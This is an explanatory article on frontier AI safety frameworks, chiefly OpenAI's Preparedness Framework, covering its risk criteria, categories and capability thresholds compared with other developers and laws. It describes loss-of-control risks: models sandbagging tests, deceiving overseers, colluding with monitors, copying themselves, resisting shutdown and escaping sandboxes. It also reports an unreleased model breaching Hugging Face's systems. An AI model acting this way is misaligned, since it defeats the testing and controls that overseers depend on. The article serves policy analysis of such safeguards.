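# Frontier AI safety frameworks and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

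## What a frontier safety framework is and where it came from

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it watches for in its models, how capable a model must be before the company acts, and what it will do then. The name comes from "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The risks include help with building biological weapons, cyberattacks on a new scale, and AI systems that escape human control. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its document the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since made them binding for the largest developers.

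All of these frameworks respond to the fact that a developer learns what a model can do only after building it. Engineers train a neural network on vast amounts of data and then test the result, rather than writing in its abilities one by one. OpenAI (2023) described its testing of GPT-4 in a statement for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. Before the release, outside experts tested the trained model for hacking, self-replication and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own for someone to acquire such a weapon, though it sometimes saved several hours of research. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, found early versions of the model ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own.

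Those answers were reassuring, but nobody knew them before training. In 2023, hardly any binding rules specified what a company had to do if the answers were worrying. The company would have had to decide after it had already built an expensive model, with competitors close behind.

### The if-then commitment

The frameworks are meant to get developers to make that decision in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or further development until it does. To make one, a developer names a risk, sets a threshold, tests whether a model reaches it, and specifies the safeguards required if it does. Karnofsky's worked example covers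 chemical and biological weapons, and the biological half is enough to show how such a commitment works.

The risk is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser. Few people know how to produce a biological weapon, and even fewer both know how and want to. A model that answered questions at every stage and looked at photographs of the work in progress would give any determined user the expert help that most would-be attackers lack.

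Next the developer describes the level of ability at which this becomes a real danger. Most frameworks use the term "capability threshold"; Karnofsky uses "tripwire". In the example, a model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky specifies that this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. The person's background matters because of what specialists call uplift, the amount a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. A trained virologist may learn nothing new from answers that could greatly improve a novice's chances.

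Testing whether a model has reached a threshold is the hard part. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices a laboratory and the model, give a second group only the laboratory, and see who managed to make the weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar technical problems, which is slow and costly, or ask the model biology questions. Answering questions is much easier than advising on a real weapon, so a model that does poorly is probably far from the threshold, but a good score is much less conclusive. Testers also have to work at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, because a model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with a better prompt, extra training or more tools. For these reasons, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with safeguards required when tests indicate that a model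 is near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

The "then" part of the example has two conditions. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined attacker from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Both conditions are needed because users have found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals altogether. A developer that cannot meet the conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky notes that in practice this likely means pausing development once warning signs appear.

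A commitment of this kind suits a sudden catastrophe that someone could prevent but, as Karnofsky says, is rather poorly suited to harms that build up over many small incidents. It also depends on someone having anticipated the risk.

### From a proposal to an industry practice

In September 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea to the public. METR had grown out of the center that tested GPT-4 for self-replication. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR asked for limits, protections, tests and a planned response, which could include a pause. For accountability, it also asked that outsiders be able to check whether a company was following its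 policy, and that the company not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

METR had been consulting several parties before it published its proposal, and the first policy came out a week before the proposal did. On 19 September, Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covered only catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation caused by deliberate misuse or by a model acting on its own against its designers' intent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was the company's promise to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outran its safety procedures. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, and METR's *Published company policies* lists versions up to 3.4.

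OpenAI announced its framework in October 2023, in the statement that described the GPT-4 tests. It said it avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make abilities jump without a significant increase in scale, and it wanted rules that would apply however the jump came about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December and acknowledged METR's proposal. It graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below with protections in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below.

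Governments then took up the idea. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not. They were to have frameworks ready by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company could set its own thresholds but was asked to seek input from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

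### What the proposers hoped for

Part of the appeal was political. METR and Karnofsky both argued that people who expected dangerous models soon and people who thought the worry premature could agree to the same conditional promise, since the second group would expect it to require little of them beyond testing.

The proposers hoped that a company with a published threshold would get its protections ready in time. If managers can estimate when models will have the dangerous ability, they know when they will need security that prevents theft of the weights and refusals that withstand jailbreaks, and they can hire accordingly. Karnofsky cited Anthropic's report that its security, red-teaming and other teams had greatly increased hiring to prepare for the next level of its policy. This is the company's own account, but it describes the mechanism the proposers had in mind.

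They also wanted a trial run for regulation. Companies could try out tests and safeguards faster than a legislature could, and lawmakers could later adopt whatever had worked. In September 2024 Karnofsky imagined voluntary commitments spreading for a year or two, then formal standards and outside audits, with rules based on proven practices perhaps two years away. California acted sooner with a less demanding law, SB 53, which requires major developers to publish a framework and follow it but, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, does not specify the standards or methods that go into it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found more broadly that the modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones made little progress.

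Neither METR nor Karnofsky thought that voluntary commitments would be enough on their own. A month after publication, METR revised its text to say that it does not intend company policies as a substitute for regulation, because readers had worried that it did. Karnofsky wrote that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to "stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities". Both also allowed for an escape clause, because a cautious developer that paused while a less careful rival continued might only give that rival the lead. METR would let a developer continue in some scenarios, provided that it had exhausted other avenues, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and had told its employees, its board and the state authorities plainly that its own work was no longer safe. These conditions are demanding, but a commitment with such a clause is still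 weaker than the bare "if X, then Y" suggests.

### Who has a framework in December 2026

Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number. Not all twelve frameworks contain an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's sense. METR found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The framework from the Canadian company Cohere, for instance, discusses malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but not the kind such commitments address.

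METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists the other eight Seoul signatories. Six had published nothing, IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, still found no framework at the Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and recommended that the French company Mistral publish one. DeepSeek has since published a framework.

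| Companies | Seoul commitments | Framework, by the latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | Signed | Published |
| IBM, Samsung | Signed | Related document only |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | Signed | None |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Policy summary published 3 December 2026 |
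| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None |

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), it sorts unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with other developers' models. L1 models are weaker than the strongest model whose weights anyone can download, and DeepSeek may release their weights after ordinary safety checks. L2 models match or beat that open-weight model, and L3 models match or beat the world's best. A new ethics committee must approve any release of L2 or L3 weights. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* adds that an L2 model must first be tested with its guardrails off, and that L3 weights stay private unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines. Because the tiers depend on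 a model's rank, a dangerous model could fall into L1 if a competitor had already released a stronger one. A threshold like Karnofsky's would not allow this.

Developers without a framework may still take precautions. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of recent models before release, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship. But outsiders have no prior promise to compare such steps with, and usually no test results. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, in The Indian Express, reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them. The companies may have run other tests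 privately. Research institutes have published some work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assessed the severe risks of current models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

China also puts more of the task on the state. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* lists developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing as the parts of China's emerging system. However, SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess a model's risks according to its capability.

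### OpenAI's version 2

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its 2023 beta, including the beta's four risk areas and four levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is a separate document for Californian and EU requirements.) OpenAI now has three Tracked Categories, the capability areas it tests for each covered deployment: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The biological High threshold, which is close to Karnofsky's tripwire, is meaningful help for a novice with a basic technical background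 in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could still occur, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. The group then recommends deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

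## Which risks are tracked, and how a risk qualifies

The Preparedness Framework leaves out many of the harms a model can cause. OpenAI decides what to include by first doing a broad risk assessment, which draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. If it finds that a capability poses a real risk of severe harm, it may make that capability a Tracked Category or a Research Category. Tracking is the heavier commitment, and to qualify for it a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

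### The five criteria

A risk is *plausible* if someone can trace a causal path from the model's abilities to a severe harm. A general worry that powerful AI could turn out badly is not enough. For a biological weapon, OpenAI divides the path into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An analyst can ask where a novice would get stuck and whether a model's advice would help them continue.

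A risk is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the harm. These tests can use a proxy for the harm, such as questions about laboratory problems, as long as high scores correlate with real danger.

A risk is *severe* if it could cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 beta used the same dollar threshold but referred only to "many individuals" instead of thousands. OpenAI set the bar high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. It uses a much lower bar for regulators. Its Frontier Governance Framework counts a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A type of cyberattack that could cause at most $5 billion in damage would therefore count under that legal document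 but fall outside the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI counts a harm as *net new* if the same kind of person could not have caused it, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of, for example, 2021 and without frontier AI. Biological weapons can qualify even though they are much older than that, because a state laboratory could produce a known pathogen in 2021 but a novice generally could not. The date is fixed because each new model might look like a small step from last year's models, even if the whole series had advanced a long way. Other developers use different baselines. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one weapons threshold, which makes that threshold harder to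 reach because those models could already help a little.

Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that either people feel it at once or no feasible measure can prevent it after the triggering event. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, traces this requirement to Meta in his long critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing the criteria. The requirement excludes harms that a society can notice and correct as they build up, which Karnofsky also thought if-then commitments handle poorly. It is the hardest of the five criteria to apply, because whether people can remedy a harm depends on who has to notice it and whether they will want to act.

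### The three categories that pass

Biological and chemical weapons fit the criteria best. The path to mass casualties is well understood, experts can write tests for each stage, and nobody can undo the release of a contagious pathogen. Because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category.

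In cybersecurity, the new risk is mostly a greater volume of attacks. Skilled people already break into computer systems, and OpenAI is concerned that a model could automate their work and shift the balance between attackers and defenders. It is also concerned that a model able to act on its own for long periods and break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run it, could disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

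AI self-improvement is a less obvious fit, since faster research does not kill anyone directly. OpenAI argues that a rapid acceleration could produce new capabilities and dangers faster than its staff can find and contain them, and that people might lose control of the system itself. The 2023 beta had covered this risk under "model autonomy". When OpenAI made it a separate category, it called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and said it had distinct tests for it. It did not explain how the acceleration would lead to thousands of deaths. Tracking a capability that could multiply all the other dangers is reasonable, but it means OpenAI accepted that a risk can qualify through an indirect route to severe harm, which matters for the case of persuasion.

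### The five Research Categories

OpenAI also studies five capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could cause or contribute to severe harm. For each, it promises to develop the threat model, work on better tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Each also has a "potential response", some much more concrete than others.

A model has *long-range autonomy* if it can carry out a long enough series of actions without human direction to complete something like a major cyberattack, tricking people if necessary. If such a model has also reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a safeguards report on misalignment, the risk that the model causes the harm by itself rather than at a user's request.

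*Autonomous replication and adaptation* covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, without relying on abilities that OpenAI already tracks. The listed response is to make this a Tracked Category, which would not itself add a safeguard. Until OpenAI wrote thresholds for the new category, it would have no set procedure for handling the model that prompted the change.

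A model is *sandbagging* when it performs significantly differently in a test than under real conditions, for example by hiding what it can do. Sandbagging would undermine the test results in every other category. OpenAI would look for a testing method that overcomes the problem, or else assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

*Undermining safeguards* includes a model deceiving people, colluding with the AI models that oversee it, and planting weaknesses in the safeguards' code. If a model that does such things is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would still work. Mowshowitz finds this response alarming. He thinks a dangerous model that actively works against its developer's controls should not be considered for release at all, and that adding more controls misses the point.

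For *nuclear and radiological* capabilities, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, since much of the relevant information is classified.

The responses for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards depend on a model having reached High or Critical in another category. OpenAI's model Astra meets that condition, since *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rated it Critical in cybersecurity. It is less clear when OpenAI will measure the research capabilities themselves, a problem the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman raised in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He also noticed that OpenAI's promise to publish test results mentions only the Tracked Categories. A system card may therefore include much about a model's biology scores and little about its autonomy, although autonomy may determine whether OpenAI has to guard against the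 model itself.

Mowshowitz would have kept both kinds of autonomy at the top level. OpenAI moved them because it judged that the threat models for them were not yet mature enough. He replied that autonomy was advancing quickly and cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were already close to being able to replicate on their own.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four areas in the 2023 beta. Mowshowitz recalls that its highest level described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. OpenAI removed the area in April 2025 and did not make it a Research Category. Some later press accounts missed the change, including Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which lists harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas.

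OpenAI gave several reasons for not tracking persuasion. It already prohibits using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as the laws it had supported in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI-made content. It also said that persuasion does not fit the criteria, and pointed to its definition of severe harm without naming the criterion that persuasion fails.

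Severity alone cannot settle whether persuasion qualifies. Today's influence operations are unlikely to kill thousands of people, but a model at the beta's highest level could talk people into violence or ruin on a very large scale. Persuasion leads to mass harm only indirectly, but so does faster AI research, which OpenAI tracks. It is also not clear that persuasion is too old a risk to qualify. Propaganda has a long history, but OpenAI's test takes scale and cost into account, and in 2021 nobody could hold a skilled, tailored conversation with each of several million people at almost no cost.

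The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a more serious obstacle. An anonymous AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than weapons or hacking. For example, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbot conversations were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories, and a test of persuasive power alone would count that as a dangerous ability. Google nevertheless added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped it, and a company representative told Axios, in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that Google had developed a new set of evaluations, some with human participants.

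The remaining requirement, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is probably the main reason for the removal. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion after finding no other technical explanation. The reasoning holds for current influence operations, because a campaign takes time, journalists and platforms can expose it, and voters can change their minds.

It holds up much less well for a far more persuasive model. Mowshowitz objects that such a model might persuade people not to stop the harm, among other things by convincing them that it was not especially persuasive. A remedy depends on human judgment, which the model would have damaged. OpenAI can hardly dismiss such a model as too exotic to plan for, since it had described one in the beta version of its framework sixteen months earlier.

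Even clearly failing one criterion would not explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. OpenAI created the Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and persuasion at the old top level seems to belong there. OpenAI gave no separate reason for leaving it out of those categories.

Outside experts disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organization that fights manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said it ignored the danger to children, to people with little understanding of AI and to people living under authoritarian governments. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to drop the category. He was somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive, but much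 less about their power to change people's views, which OpenAI had concentrated on. Version 2 still covers deception aimed at a model's overseers, under the heading of undermining safeguards, but it no longer tracks the effect on other people.

### Why nuclear weapons became a research topic

In version 2, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats out of the tracked group, even though nuclear weapons meet the severity requirement more easily than anything it tracks and their effects are immediate and irreversible. OpenAI gave two arguments for the change, and they support different conclusions.

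One argument that the nuclear risk is low is that a would-be bomb maker needs fissile material, specialized equipment and ballistics, none of which a chatbot can supply. The basic ideas behind a weapon are already public. If lack of material is what holds attackers back, better advice helps them little, and it is less plausible that a model would lead to an explosion.

The other argument is that the expertise needed to make a working weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Testers may not know the right answer, so they cannot easily judge whether a model's answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. The risk therefore fails the measurability criterion, which implies that OpenAI does not know how large the risk is.

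The formal reason for not tracking the risk is that OpenAI cannot measure it well enough to set a threshold and test against it. Not tracking the risk is still sensible for nuclear weapons, mainly because of the physical barriers to building them. OpenAI also continues to train its models to refuse high-risk weapons questions and tests whether they do. Mowshowitz objected to most of the other changes but accepted this one as reasonable prioritization, though he was surprised that OpenAI and the government had not yet solved the problem of classified testing.

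The case is weaker for radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, requires no fissile material or secret design, so neither argument applies well to it. OpenAI calls the radiological risk related but distinct, and says it will focus its research on nuclear risk because the harm would probably be much greater. A dirty bomb might not cause thousands of grave injuries, but OpenAI has not argued this in detail.

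### How other developers and the law draw the list

Anthropic also has no nuclear threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in one domain, which has a chapter in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The framework has three other domains: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research combined with misalignment. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 divided risks into malicious use and loss of control.

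The two legal lists also differ. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act, names four risks that developers must always assess. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what a model does.

| Developer or law | Weapons and cyberattacks | AI research and self-improvement | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
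| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | Biological, chemical and cyber tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | No category | Four Research Categories on autonomy and evasion |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; no cyber or nuclear threshold | Automated research in key domains | No category | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |
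| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN and cyber | Machine-learning research | Yes, labelled exploratory | In the same domain as machine-learning research |
| Meta (February 2025) | Chemical, biological and cyber | No category | No category | No category |
| xAI (August 2025) | Malicious use, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks | No category | No category | Yes |
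| EU Code of Practice (2025) | CBRN and cyber | One possible source of loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | No category | No category | Evading the developer's or user's control; serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight |

An empty cell means that the developer's framework does not link a level of model ability to a planned response for that risk. The developer may still address the risk in other ways. Anthropic's policy, for instance, has no threshold for cyberattacks because, the company explains, it wants the document to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and meets legal requirements in separate documents.

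Biological weapons appear in every row. Harmful manipulation appears in the fewest, only those for Google and the EU. Google treats it as misuse in which people use a very manipulative model to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. OpenAI's definition for regulators focuses more on politics, mentioning influence operations and election interference. OpenAI had to write a definition because the Code covers manipulation. The subject therefore returned to OpenAI's published risk documents in May 2026, thirteen months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

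Manipulation has returned in only a modest way. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for its other three legal categories, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is close to its position in 2025. This is reasonable for influence operations, because they depend on accounts, networks and timing that no test of a single model would reproduce, but monitoring offers little protection against a model that could do serious damage before anyone noticed.

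Almost all developers now cover loss of control in some form, but they don't agree on what to look for. Anthropic's threshold depends on a model's position as well as its ability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. An equally capable model without that access would not qualify. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

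Google groups the subject with machine-learning research. It reasons that a model able to accelerate AI development could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks, whether those risks come from misuse or from the model itself. In April 2026 it added a lower warning level for stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to hide its actions and to understand its circumstances.

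OpenAI splits loss of control into several risks. It tracks self-improvement and treats autonomy, replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research topics. Its Frontier Governance Framework groups these risks under one heading, with tiers that OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026. No category in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework sets such a limit.

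### Whether a risk must be measurable to count

Mowshowitz's deepest objection to version 2 is that OpenAI protects only against dangers that someone has already named, described and found a way to test. The 2023 beta had also reserved a place for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had yet identified. Version 2 has no such place, and OpenAI will instead revise the framework when it learns of a new risk. Mowshowitz thinks this defeats the purpose of preparing. He accepts that a list can work while models do only what people could anticipate. If a system knows more than its developers, he expects the failure to come from something that is not on the list.

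An if-then commitment needs a condition that somebody can observe. If nobody can tell whether a model has reached a threshold, the threshold cannot trigger anything, and the company will do whatever it would have done anyway. The "unknown unknowns" category in the beta framework supports this. Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI removed it, because it had never made sense to him and OpenAI had ignored it. The five criteria also give critics something specific to dispute, as happened with persuasion.

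But the reply shows only that an unmeasurable risk cannot trigger a rule automatically, and OpenAI's own rules are not automatic. Its Safety Advisory Group weighs all the available evidence, not just test scores. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI can use judgment to decide a case in biology, it could do the same for autonomy. Mowshowitz proposes, roughly, that OpenAI define High and Critical levels for the Research Categories now, judge them qualitatively until better tests exist, and treat a model suspected of reaching High as if it had.

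Other developers already set thresholds for risks that lack well-tested evaluations. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess, but the other fields remain in the definition. Google has a threshold for manipulation that it calls exploratory. Thresholds like these are easier to neglect than those with well-tested evaluations, but they give outsiders a stated level to ask about, which OpenAI's Research Categories lack.

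This still leaves dangers that nobody has thought of. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then changed part of its approach, and wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed safeguards beyond the current Preparedness Framework. Among other changes, it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations involving tool use, for every model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. This monitoring depends on a model's overall capability, so OpenAI can apply it without first identifying a specific risk.

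## Where the capability thresholds are set

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each Tracked Category for how capable a model must be before the company has to act. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing threat, such as terrorist attacks with known germs and poisons. It is Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, for example by helping an expert design a pathogen unlike any known one.

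### OpenAI's six thresholds

| Category and level | What the model can do | Baseline | Harm OpenAI fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | More frequent terrorist attacks with known agents |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a very dangerous new agent, or make a regulated or new biological agent from start to finish with connected equipment and no human help | None | Millions of deaths |
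| Cybersecurity, High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Existing bottlenecks, with no date | A much greater volume of existing kinds of attack |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new attack strategies from a general goal | None | A catastrophe caused by one actor through military, industrial or OpenAI systems |
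| AI self-improvement, High | Help as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Research speeds up before safety and security work is ready |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up | The pace of progress in 2024 | New risks, including loss of control, appear faster than people can manage them |

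The High biological threshold covers a model helping a novice, while the Critical threshold covers a model helping an expert or working without a user. The fully automated route to Critical includes known, regulated agents as well as new ones, so the absence of a human, rather than the weapon, may be what is unprecedented.

The cybersecurity thresholds do not specify what kind of attacker the model would help. In its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, OpenAI reuses most of the wording of the High threshold for a middle tier but adds that the model gives substantial help to "small organizations". The type of attacker matters because a tool that greatly helps a small criminal group may add little to what a state intelligence agency can already do.

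The High threshold for self-improvement fits the general rule least well, since a good engineering assistant does not increase any existing threat. OpenAI treats this level as a milestone by which it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security needed at Critical.

### What a fivefold speed-up would mean

Critical self-improvement is the only one of the six thresholds with a number that can be used in a calculation. OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached it. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is that the model causes a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies that a generation took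 about 20 weeks in 2024.

At the Critical pace of one generation every four weeks, OpenAI would produce 6.5 generations in half a year, compared with 1.3 at the 2024 pace of one every 20 weeks. Those 6.5 generations would have taken two and a half years at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's staff would have about four weeks to test each generation and prepare safeguards before the next one arrived.

Requiring the pace to last several months makes the measurement more reliable, because a single quick release could be luck, but it also delays the result. If "several" means three months, OpenAI will have gone through about three generations, equivalent to 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before it can confirm the speed-up. At Critical, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but much of the acceleration would already have happened by then. OpenAI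 therefore depends on the early sign, a "superhuman" research agent, and it does not define how to measure one.

Checking the speed requires dates for the start and end of a generation. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. The step from o1 to o3 therefore took 14 weeks from preview to announcement, 19 weeks between full releases, or 31 weeks from preview to full release. A fifth of each interval is roughly three, four or six weeks. Release dates also reflect safety testing and business decisions. The dates when training finished would be more useful, but outsiders rarely learn them.

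A checker would also need a fixed scale for measuring capability, because a company that released smaller updates more often could otherwise appear to have sped up. It would be hardest to show that the model caused the faster progress, since OpenAI might have bought more chips or hired more researchers. To separate these effects, the checker would need records of OpenAI's computing power, staff and use of AI in research, and ideally a comparison of similar projects done with and without the model. OpenAI's promise to publish test results does not specifically mention any of this.

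### How Anthropic and Google measure faster research

Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but has had trouble defining what that means. In February 2026, it said a model would reach the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Some readers pointed out that this could refer to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its log of policy changes that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities. Researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily produce twice the progress, since they may still have to wait for computing power.

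The current policy gives a numerical example in which a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold increase in effective scale. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' progress into one, an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would fit five years' progress into one, an increase of about 59,000 times.

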